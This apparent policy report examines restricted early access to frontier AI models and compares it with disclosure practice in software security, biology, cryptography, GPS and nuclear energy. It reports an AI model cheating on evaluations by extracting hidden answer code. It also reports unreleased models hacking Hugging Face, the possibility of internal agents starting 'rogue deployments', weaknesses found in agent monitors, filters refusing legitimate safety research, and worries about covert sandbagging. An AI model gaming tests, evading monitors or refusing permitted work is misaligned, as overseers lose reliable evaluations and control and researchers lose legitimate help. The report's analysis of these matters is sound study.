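Even with this access, METR could not measure the model's abilities reliably. It normally estimates a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such cases:

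| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of the general trend in AI and partly because of other test scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

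Evaluators sometimes contradict a developer in public. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for which Anthropic shared non-public material, found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it free use of their models. The same page lists METR's published evaluations of individual models, none of which covers a Mythos model.

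Evaluators are also short of staff and time. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. Money may not be the main obstacle, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It also disclosed that month that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the incident gives developers some reason to be careful about how many evaluators they admit.

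### Is the danger a sales pitch?

Some people, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, saw the restricted launch of Mythos as a publicity stunt. In remarks quoted by Transformer, Altman said "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in a few hands, and compared Anthropic's approach to announcing a bomb and selling a bomb shelter for $100 million. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, but the suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also tells customers and investors that the model is very powerful.

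AISI's results are strong evidence that Anthropic did not invent the danger. AISI designed its own tests, has no product to sell, and found that Mythos Preview could finish a simulated network attack that no earlier model had finished. It also reported that in April the model could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial system, a failure that an advertisement would have left out. AISI noted, however, that the model got stuck on the ordinary computer network and might have handled the industrial equipment better.

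AISI's analysis supports Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities, but a little less strongly than Willison thought. AISI used practice targets and did not check the thousands of flaws Anthropic said it had found in real software. Mozilla's fixes are better evidence for the claim. But curl's maintainer rejected more than half of the reports he had assessed, and outside reviewers often disagreed with the model's severity ratings. Anthropic was right that the model was unusually capable, but its headline numbers probably overstated the flaws' severity.

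The dangerous capability of Mythos Preview doesn't prove that Anthropic had to withhold it. Within three weeks, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 with filters, and that model did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's network test. Anthropic could perhaps have released Mythos Preview in a similar form if those filters were good enough, but if they weren't, OpenAI took a serious risk with other people's security. The public can't tell whether the filters were good enough, because AISI was unable to verify the final version.

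The tests can't settle Anthropic's motives either. It may have been sincerely worried and also have known that the warning would help sales.

### Research that the safeguards block

Most safety researchers outside the companies are not official evaluators and have to use the public models. They need these models to study how AI behaves and to speed up their own work. In the summer of 2026, several of them described problems with the safeguards on Fable 5. Researchers studying how to keep AI systems under control said that cyber filters had become a serious obstacle, even on the older Opus 4.8. Fable also refused to help with some strategy research unrelated to hacking, and with some work on training small experimental models.

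One researcher, however, had processed about two million tokens of work on small models without a refusal. Another stopped using Fable for such work, partly out of fear that it might secretly give worse answers instead of refusing. These few accounts don't show how much research the filters prevented.

Vetted security professionals can apply to OpenAI or Anthropic to have fewer of their cybersecurity requests refused, but the researchers knew of no similar programme for studying AI itself. At least one evaluator had no access to a version of Fable without the filters on AI research. Anthropic chose Glasswing members for the importance of their software, so a safety group would not have got in by improving its security.

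Kembery and colleagues warned in 2024 that restricting access too tightly could delay safety research until models were more dangerous. If only a developer's staff can use its best model freely, they can also make safety claims faster than outsiders can check them.

### What can governments demand to see?

European officials don't have to rely entirely on a developer's goodwill, because the EU's AI Act lets the European AI Office request information and documents from developers (Article 91) and evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts (Article 92). RUSI contrasts these powers with the American procedure and stresses that they have a published legal basis. In the United States, the test that decides which models officials may ask to see early is classified. RUSI also asks whether the 30 days in the US order are the minimum a cyber review needs or just what could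 be negotiated.

Published powers don't guarantee good access. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator and can act on what it finds. The EU's code of practice doesn't define "appropriate access". It mentions versions with the fewest safeguards as a possibility but tells developers to consider the security risk. A developer and an evaluator could therefore both cite the code and still disagree about whether a week with a filtered version was enough.

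The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so the AI Office may have little power over a model that never leaves an American company. Even when officials inspect a model, the public may not learn what they found.

### Models that never leave the company

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely, and that some thought the companies should not release them. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates and said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

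OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

A model used only inside its company is the extreme case of early access, because only the developer's own staff can use it and their head start has no end date. Glasswing's partners could at least search and repair their own code. With an internal model, the developer alone decides which problems to work on, and everyone else benefits only from what it chooses to share. Mills describes the option of selling products for business or science while keeping the model itself internal. Claude Security already does something similar with Mythos 5. The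 developer can also use the model to build its successor, which could extend the developer's lead.

Outsiders can sometimes judge an internal model by its output. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check the proof without using the model. The proof is excellent evidence of the model's ability, but it does not show whether Anthropic can control the model. Evidence about control has come partly from accidents. According to Mills, unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR later published a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved in that incident.

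Evaluators can also work inside the companies before anything goes wrong. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people knowing. METR staff also spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses in both.

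The public sees only part of this evidence. According to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement, METR first wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the use of its non-public information. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR has less reason than the companies to play down what it found.

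## How does computer security handle advance knowledge of flaws?

People who find software flaws have long had to decide whom to warn about a danger before the public hears of it, and over almost forty years they have developed written rules for this. AI developers now face the same choice. The security rules work well when one finder deals with one software maker, but less well when a flaw affects many companies at once, which is closer to early access to a frontier model.

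### From open conflict to written rules

At first there were no rules for disclosing flaws. Some finders published them immediately, on mailing lists such as BugTraq or in magazines such as Phrack. Software makers, or vendors, sometimes denied that the flaws existed, and many people treated finders as criminals. Aspen Digital recounts that this conflict harmed users.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, passes reports of flaws from the people who find them to vendors and helps the two sides agree on when to publish. Similar centres followed elsewhere, and together they set up an international forum, FIRST. Their practices later became formal standards, including ISO/IEC 29147 on disclosing flaws and ISO/IEC 30111 on handling them inside a company.

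Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told the US Senate that disclosure between one finder and one vendor was "largely a solved problem", but that disclosure involving many vendors was not. Manion managed CERT/CC's technical work on vulnerabilities and co-edited both standards. Coordinating many vendors is difficult because most products contain parts made by someone else, and a flaw in one shared component can force dozens of companies to update. Manion proposes that the finder first tell whoever made the flawed part, then the companies that build on it. In rare cases, cloud providers and operators of critical infrastructure also hear before the public does.

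A finder usually also sets a deadline, after which the details are published whether or not a patch exists. Landolt and colleagues give 90 days as the industry norm, with a possible 30-day extension. The period can be much shorter if attackers already know about the flaw. In 2013, for example, Google's policy generally allowed vendors 60 days for critical flaws but only seven for those under active attack.

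### Why set a deadline?

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, explain why neither instant publication nor indefinite secrecy is best. In their model, a body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of the harm that attacks do to its users, so it has too little reason to hurry. Instant publication gives it a reason, but also reveals the flaw to attackers before users have a patch. A deadline gives the vendor a reason to finish the patch before publication can do much damage.

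A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a patch that takes *x* days costs the vendor $16 million / *x*, because faster work needs more engineers. While the flaw is secret, attackers who find it independently do $10,000 of harm a day. Once it is public, they do $360,000 of harm a day until the patch comes out. Assume also that the vendor bears one ninth of the harm and that everyone installs the patch as soon as it comes out.

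If nobody sets a deadline, the vendor minimises 16,000,000/*x* + (10,000/9)*x*, which gives *x* = 120 days. With any deadline between 20 and 120 days, its cheapest choice is to finish on that day.

| Policy | Patch ready after | Cost of patch | Harm from attacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 20 days | $0.80m | $7.20m | $8.00m |
| 40-day deadline | 40 days | $0.40m | $0.40m | $0.80m |
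| 90-day deadline | 90 days | $0.18m | $0.90m | $1.08m |
| Secret until patched | 120 days | $0.13m | $1.20m | $1.33m |

The best deadline depends on how much harm attackers do while the flaw is secret. If that harm were four times as great, the best deadline in this example would fall from 40 days to 20. AI tends to increase the harm, and so shorten the best deadline, because a flaw that one model can find is easier for someone with a similar model to find.

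Users don't all install a patch at once, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* accounts for both problems and finds that releasing a patch can be the best policy only when attackers can search for zero-days cheaply. If searching is expensive, attackers might never find the flaw without the patch. Cheap AI searches therefore strengthen the case for releasing patches, since attackers will probably find the flaws anyway.

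There is less agreement about whether searching for flaws makes software safer. Landolt and colleagues cite Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software quality.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, open-source software that websites use to encrypt traffic. For two years it let attackers read parts of a server's memory without leaving a trace. A Google researcher found it in March 2014, and Google then decided who heard about it first.

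The Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* reconstructs the timeline of the bug's disclosure. Google had written a patch by 21 March but did not tell OpenSSL until 1 April. By then it had told "some infrastructure providers", which it refused to name. CloudFlare, which helps to run many websites, patched its servers on 31 March, and its competitor Akamai did so on 4 April after a tip from someone in the OpenSSL community. Facebook also knew early but would not say who had told it. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Twitter, Yahoo and Australia's national computer emergency team all found out when the public did, on 7 April. Some of Yahoo's services remained vulnerable for up to two days afterwards.

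The secret came out early because a second team found the same flaw. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, told only Finland's national cybersecurity centre, according to the centre's post on Openwall. The centre also wrote there that it had told OpenSSL a couple of hours before the public announcement and had planned to warn makers of Linux systems next. OpenSSL feared that if two groups knew, criminals might too, so it published at once. The makers of Linux systems had been expecting an announcement on 9 April. A member of the security team at Debian, one of those systems, complained on the oss-sec mailing list that people close to Google, OpenSSL and Red Hat had known early, while Debian had to rush out its updates after publication.

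Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, called Google selfish for telling its friends before OpenSSL. The security analyst Patrick Gray defended Google, saying it was reasonable for the company to fix its own servers first and that 11 more days mattered little for a two-year-old flaw. Gray is probably right that the delay added little risk, but his defence doesn't explain why CloudFlare heard before OpenSSL, the only organisation that could give everyone an official fix.

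There is no evidence that anyone on Google's list leaked the flaw to attackers. It is more worrying that two teams independently found the two-year-old flaw within about a month of each other, without modern AI. A company that withholds a flaw, or a model, can't assume that no one else has it.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in the design of processors. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and doing some of the work in advance. Attackers could use traces of that work to read memory that should have been off limits, including passwords and encryption keys. Google's researchers reported the flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Digital Trends reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, twice extended its usual 90-day deadline for making flaws public, eventually to 9 January 2018.

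The chipmakers needed help from companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, because a repair usually required changes to both the processor and the operating system. Intel chose which of its customers to tell. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* reports that Intel told the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, and that Huawei also learned of the flaws before the public did. The US Department of Homeland Security did not know about the flaws in advance. ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* describes letters in which other technology companies told Congress that Intel had not informed the government's computer emergency team during those six months. The White House's top cybersecurity official said the NSA had not known about the flaws either.

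The story broke on 3 January, six days early. According to Manion, information had been appearing in public since November. Intel said it had planned to brief the government before the announcement but the leak came first. Senators from both parties complained, partly because Chinese companies, and therefore perhaps the Chinese government, had known before the US government. Intel turned down an invitation to the hearing.

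Some of the first fixes were faulty. Intel's update made computers unstable, and a patch for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion blames the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, a lack of time to prepare. Six months of secrecy did not give everyone enough time, because many who needed to prepare were not on the list.

Manion still judged the process "reasonably successful", since large companies had protected many users at once, but thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing leaks. CERT/CC, which nobody had consulted, normally tells more vendors and accepts the added risk of a leak. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had warned privately. Manion also advised keeping the secret for a shorter time when more parties know it.

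The companies had a reason not to tell governments. If Intel had told the US government, China and the EU could have asked for the same treatment, and any of them might have used the flaws for spying. Microsoft has a programme that gives qualified governments five days' notice of flaws, but this would not have helped because the news came out six days early. The complaints had some effect. When researchers found new variants of the flaws in 2018, several companies told the US government more than a month before publication, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*.

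### Microsoft's early warnings

Google and Intel put together their lists for a single emergency, but Microsoft has run a permanent programme, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), since 2008. Microsoft uses it to tell security companies about flaws shortly before releasing the patches, so that the companies' products can block attacks from the first day. About 100 companies belonged to MAPP in 2025. Most received the details 24 hours ahead, and a smaller group got them earlier.

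Any maker of security software can apply to join MAPP, but Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* leaves the final decision to the company's "sole discretion". Microsoft requires members to sign a confidentiality agreement, use the information to protect Microsoft's customers and disclose any duty they have to report flaws to others. Members may not sell tools for attacking networks, even for authorised tests. Ten days after each release they must comment on the information they received, and after 30 days they must report which flaws they protected customers against. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't. It lists its members publicly.

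The programme has leaked at least once. In May 2012, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, for breaking its confidentiality agreement by disclosing information about a serious Windows flaw. In 2021, Microsoft investigated two other Chinese members after attackers, including a Chinese state-sponsored group, exploited flaws in its Exchange email software before the patches came out. According to Lawfare, those attacks affected hundreds of thousands of servers.

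The third case concerned SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A researcher demonstrated a flaw in it at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. Microsoft planned to release a patch on 8 July, but at least three Chinese groups attacked the day before. TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems* reports that up to 400 organisations were targeted. They included hospitals and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

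Suspicion fell on MAPP because the attacks began just as members were due to receive the details. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) found that at least 19 members were Chinese companies, and that 12 of these also supplied flaws to a database run by China's foreign intelligence service. Since 2021, Chinese law had required companies to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, and research by Dakota Cary, a consultant at the American security company SentinelOne, indicated that the intelligence service could see those reports. A Chinese member could therefore have passed the flaw to a government that hacks Microsoft's customers by obeying Chinese law.

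This evidence is circumstantial. Nobody has publicly identified a member that leaked the SharePoint flaw, and the contest had already alerted attackers that SharePoint had a serious weakness. The experts also disagreed about what Microsoft should do. Cary accused Chinese companies of abusing a trusted process, while Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, thought keeping them in the programme was still useful because it helps the United States better understand what China can do.

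Microsoft kept the Chinese members but gave them less notice and less detail. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the new limits cover every country where companies must report flaws to the government. Members there now get six hours' notice and a general description, without sample code that demonstrates the flaw. Other members can get 24 hours or five days. The rule leaves Chinese security companies less time to protect their customers, but it targets the specific risk and any applicant can understand it. The US export directive of June 2026, which cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was much less precise.

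### When a government finds the flaw

A government that finds a flaw can have it repaired or use it to spy. Since 2010, the United States has had a formal procedure for this decision, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It stayed secret until 2014, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence revealed it in response to a Bloomberg report that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years. The office denied the report and cited the process as evidence that the government would have disclosed such a serious flaw.

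Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how the U.S. government decides whether to disclose a flaw. An agency that finds a flaw describes it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one working day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work. If the agencies can't agree, they vote. If the decision is to disclose, the agency has seven working days to do so. The board reviews each undisclosed flaw every year, or sooner if it learns that criminals or foreign spies are using it.

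The agencies on the review board include some that mainly defend networks and some that also break into them. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) lists the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department, the CIA, the FBI and the NSA among them. The NSA serves as the secretariat. No outsider represents the people who use the software. Some flaws never reach the board, including those an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement or receives from a foreign government on similar terms.

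The process has a poor record on openness. According to Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, only the NSA reviewed flaws between 2010 and 2013, and it did not do so in the way the rules required. The government released the rules in 2016 because of a lawsuit, and voluntarily published a revised version the next year. A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) welcomed the new version but warned that "this is policy not law", so any administration could rewrite it. Congress later required annual reports with a public part. The public parts should go back to 2018, but by early 2025 the government had released only one, for 2023.

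That one-page report, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, states that agencies disclosed 39 flaws, 29 of them new and ten that had come up in earlier years. It doesn't give the number they kept. Officials have long said that the process leads to disclosure more than 90% of the time. If that was true of the new flaws in 2023, agencies kept only about three of them, but nobody outside government can check. That estimate would also exclude flaws that are exempt from review. The report was supposed to include the number of disclosed flaws that vendors had patched, but the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

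This record matters for early access because the US government now examines frontier models before their release. An agency that uses such a model to find flaws in common software faces the same choice between repairing and exploiting them, but with many more flaws. The rules of the process cover flaws that agencies discover themselves, so they should also cover flaws found with a model. But the NSA runs the process's secretariat and also decides which models count as covered frontier models, and it has an interest in leaving some flaws unrepaired.

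### What carries over to AI models?

Computer security's rules for choosing who gets advance knowledge are the part of its practice that carries over best to AI models. An AI developer can start with those who can repair the most widely used software, as Manion advises for a single flaw, and plan a shorter period of restriction as it admits more members. It can ask applicants whether any law could force them to hand over what they learn. It can also require members to report what they protected, as Microsoft does, but the published rules of the Cyber Verification Program and Daybreak do not require members to share findings. Aspen Digital wants early access to follow public rules modelled on coordinated disclosure.

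The timing rules carry over less well to AI models. Once people have installed the patch for a flaw, attackers gain nothing from knowing about it, but a model is a general tool that keeps finding new flaws. No patch makes Mythos harmless, so its developer needs some other reason to end the restriction, such as better safeguards or the arrival of similar models elsewhere. The 90-day norm is therefore little help in deciding how long a model's head start should be.

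Withholding a model also affects more people than keeping a flaw secret. Hardly anyone outside security needs the details of an unpatched flaw, so keeping them secret for three months deprives few people of anything useful. But people use frontier models to write ordinary programs, study proteins and prove theorems, and they lose all of that if the developer withholds the whole model. This is a good argument for blocking only the dangerous abilities, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5. However, a developer can revoke a partner's access to a model by closing its account, whereas Microsoft can't take back what it has told a partner about a flaw.

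A model's release date would also work differently from Arora and colleagues' deadline, which puts pressure on a vendor that can write the patch but would rather do it later. The release date would put pressure on thousands of organisations at once, including hospitals and volunteer maintainers who have nobody to assign to the work. It might make Microsoft work faster, but many of the others would still be unprepared.

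AI is also weakening coordinated disclosure. Landolt and colleagues argue that it works only if attackers don't already know the flaw, if vendors patch faster than others rediscover it, and if installing a patch takes less time than turning it into an exploit. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take attackers days or weeks and now takes hours. This is why they extend the theory from the timing of a flaw's publication to the timing of a model's release. A vendor can no longer count on 90 days to fix a flaw before attackers find it, even if everyone it told keeps the secret.

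## How have biology, cryptography, satellite navigation and nuclear energy restricted release?

Software companies and the people who find flaws worked out the rules of coordinated disclosure largely among themselves. In biology, cryptography, satellite navigation and nuclear energy, a government usually decided what to hold back, or at least published the rules for getting access. Most of these restrictions ended or loosened long ago, so it is easier to see who got privileged access, how long it lasted and what everyone else lost.

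### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died. In 2011, two research teams altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use because their flu resembles human flu in some ways. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the teams. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The papers the teams sent to the journals Science and Nature showed that it could, but also described how to make such a virus.

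The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, whether the journals should publish it. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the board spent five and a half weeks on the papers, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods and data, which only people with a legitimate need would receive. The recommendation was unanimous but not binding, and the journals chose to delay publication.

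The plan needed a secure way to share the missing details, and none existed. In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to discuss the problem, including representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. In their report, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they asked who would control access, by what criteria, and whether laboratories in many countries could keep the details confidential. The group saw no way to settle these questions quickly, partly because national and international laws were so complicated. Redaction might not have worked anyway, because the teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could have worked out the missing details. The group preferred full publication, once safety had been reviewed and a plan made for explaining the research to the public.

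In March, the board read revised versions of the papers, heard a classified briefing and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought the papers would not soon help anyone make a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise threatening strains. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses appeared to be both airborne and as dangerous as the original. The eighteen experts disagreed about what the viruses could do despite having seen the same evidence, and an independent board for AI models could easily have the same problem.

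The advice to redact had stood for just over four months, and both papers came out later in 2012. Health officials had to wait for the mutation data, although there is no evidence that this harmed anyone. In January, flu researchers had agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* reports that the pause lasted a year. The board still wanted a secure channel for future papers. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* quotes one of its members, Michael Osterholm, complaining that its recommendations had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

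### Virus samples in return for vaccines

The H5N1 researchers had received their samples through a WHO network that passes viruses from the countries where they occur to laboratories elsewhere. Under WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which took effect in May 2011 after years of difficult negotiation, countries share their viruses and receive benefits in return, including a share of vaccines in a pandemic. WHO describes virus sharing and benefit sharing as "on equal footing". Laboratories that receive the samples must also work with scientists in the country of origin and credit them.

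All of WHO's member states adopted the framework, and its terms are public. It gives countries that can't make their own vaccines a claim on the results of research that depends on their samples. In December 2011, WHO warned that the H5N1 studies must not undermine this agreement. Withholding the methods from countries that had supplied viruses would have made it harder to persuade them to keep sharing samples.

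Open-source maintainers are in a similar position to those countries, because Glasswing's members use the model to search code the maintainers wrote. Some maintainers have received donations or access in return, but they have no agreed right to either. They also have less bargaining power, because a country can refuse to send its next virus sample, but maintainers can't withhold code that anyone can already download.

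### The NSA's review of research papers

In the 1970s, academics began publishing research on encryption, a field that the NSA had dominated. The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or learn about weaknesses in American ones. In 1977, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting such papers at a conference might break arms export law. The NSA's director said the employee had acted alone. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them.

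Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the compromise that followed. A nine-member study group, which included academics and the NSA's general counsel, rejected compulsory review. It proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, so the agency would see new results before the public did. The NSA would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. Authors could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could still publish if they lost the appeal.

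By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It objected to two and settled both cases with their authors. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) called the system a failure because researchers had largely ignored it. That seems too harsh, since the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, although a few institutions may have sent most of the 46. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, already routinely sent the NSA its cryptography research.

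The review placed little burden on most authors, but some worried about what it might lead to. George Davida, a computer scientist in the study group, voted against the proposal, partly because he feared a voluntary system would become compulsory. The NSA, by contrast, complained that a major breakthrough might get past the review.

Wallerstein doubted that the system would suit other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and few of their papers raised problems. The agency reviewing the papers also had expertise in the subject. Frontier AI also has only a few leading developers, but the dangerous cases are not rare, because each new generation of models has been better at hacking than the last.

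### Weaker encryption for ordinary customers

The government restricted products more successfully than papers. It classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed an individual licence to sell it abroad from the State Department, which relied on the NSA's advice. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that approval could take months and that officials could refuse a sale even if the buyer could easily get similar equipment elsewhere.

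In 1992, the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer could break one in about a month. The government's own standard used 56-bit keys, which took 65,536 times as much work to break, so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years.

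Some customers could buy stronger encryption than others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department generally allowed only 40-bit keys but let banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies have some 56-bit products. In 1997, the government began to approve keys of any length for financial transactions. A year later, it extended its favourable treatment of banks to insurers, health organisations and, with some limits, online merchants. Banks were a reasonable choice because they had a lot to protect and were unlikely to be military opponents. But someone abroad who wanted to keep their email private had no comparable way to qualify.

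The limits weakened encryption inside the United States too, although Americans could legally use any strength they liked. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a stronger version for the domestic market would have cost extra and shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior, so many companies sold the weaker version everywhere.

In late 1996 the government offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way to recover users' keys, which would help the authorities read messages. It dropped this condition in 1998, but by then many users wanted 128-bit keys.

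As online trade grew, businesses needed strong encryption, and the government could not stop programmers from sharing it. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year without bringing charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book, probably because the Constitution protects freedom of the press.

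In 1999 a bill to loosen export controls on encryption passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The Clinton administration then kept control of the decision by announcing that it would change the rules itself. From January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most non-government customers after a technical review. According to Diffie and Landau, the United States had used export controls to limit the spread of encryption for fifty years, and the controls had worked for the first forty.

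The weak products caused trouble long after the rules changed, because software still supported the old export keys. In 2015, researchers discovered a way to exploit this, which they called FREAK. When a browser connects to a website, it lists the types of encryption it can use. An attacker between the two could change that list to request an export key. Many browsers accepted the weak key they had not requested, and the attacker could then break it. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that more than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. The restriction was meant to help the government spy on foreigners, but it left Americans exposed as well. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) concluded that the export rules had directly harmed people using modern encryption.

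### Degraded GPS

The US Department of Defense built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for the armed forces, but anyone could use its public signal for free. For about ten years, the department deliberately added errors to that signal, a practice called Selective Availability, and only the military could use the full accuracy. The aviation journalist Ramon Lopez reported that civilian users could find their position to within 100 metres, compared with 10 metres or better without the errors. All civilian users received the same degraded signal, so the policy gave no company an advantage over its competitors.

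Civilian engineers got around the errors by placing a receiver at a precisely known position, measuring how far off the satellite signals were and broadcasting a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, correcting errors that another part of the government had added. But users needed extra equipment and had to be within range of a station.

In March 1996, President Clinton promised to end Selective Availability by 2006 and to review it every year from 2000. It ended at midnight on 1 May 2000, in the first year of reviews. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said that the Secretary of Defense had recommended the change in coordination with other departments and the head of the CIA. They expected it to have little effect on national security, partly because the military had shown that it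 could deny the signal in a single region instead.

By then, GPS had more than 4 million users, and the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) projected that the $8 billion market for its applications would double within three years. The announcement presented the better signal as a gift to these users, but it also showed what they had gone without. Clinton gave the example of emergency crews, who would now be able to tell which side of a highway to go to.

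The official US page *Selective Availability* notes that in 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. A future president would therefore be unable to switch it back on in those satellites.

### Permits for nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information about making nuclear weapons, producing their materials and generating nuclear power. It called this information "restricted data" and put a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of it. Private companies needed some of the data to design power stations, so in the 1950s the commission gave them access through permits. In the first half of 1956, it also issued three permits to build power reactors.

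The Atomic Energy Commission granted access permits under a published regulation, so companies could read the conditions before they applied. By the late 1950s it had more than 1,400 permits in force, about seven times the number of members Project Glasswing had in June 2026. About 58% of the permits covered information classified as Secret.

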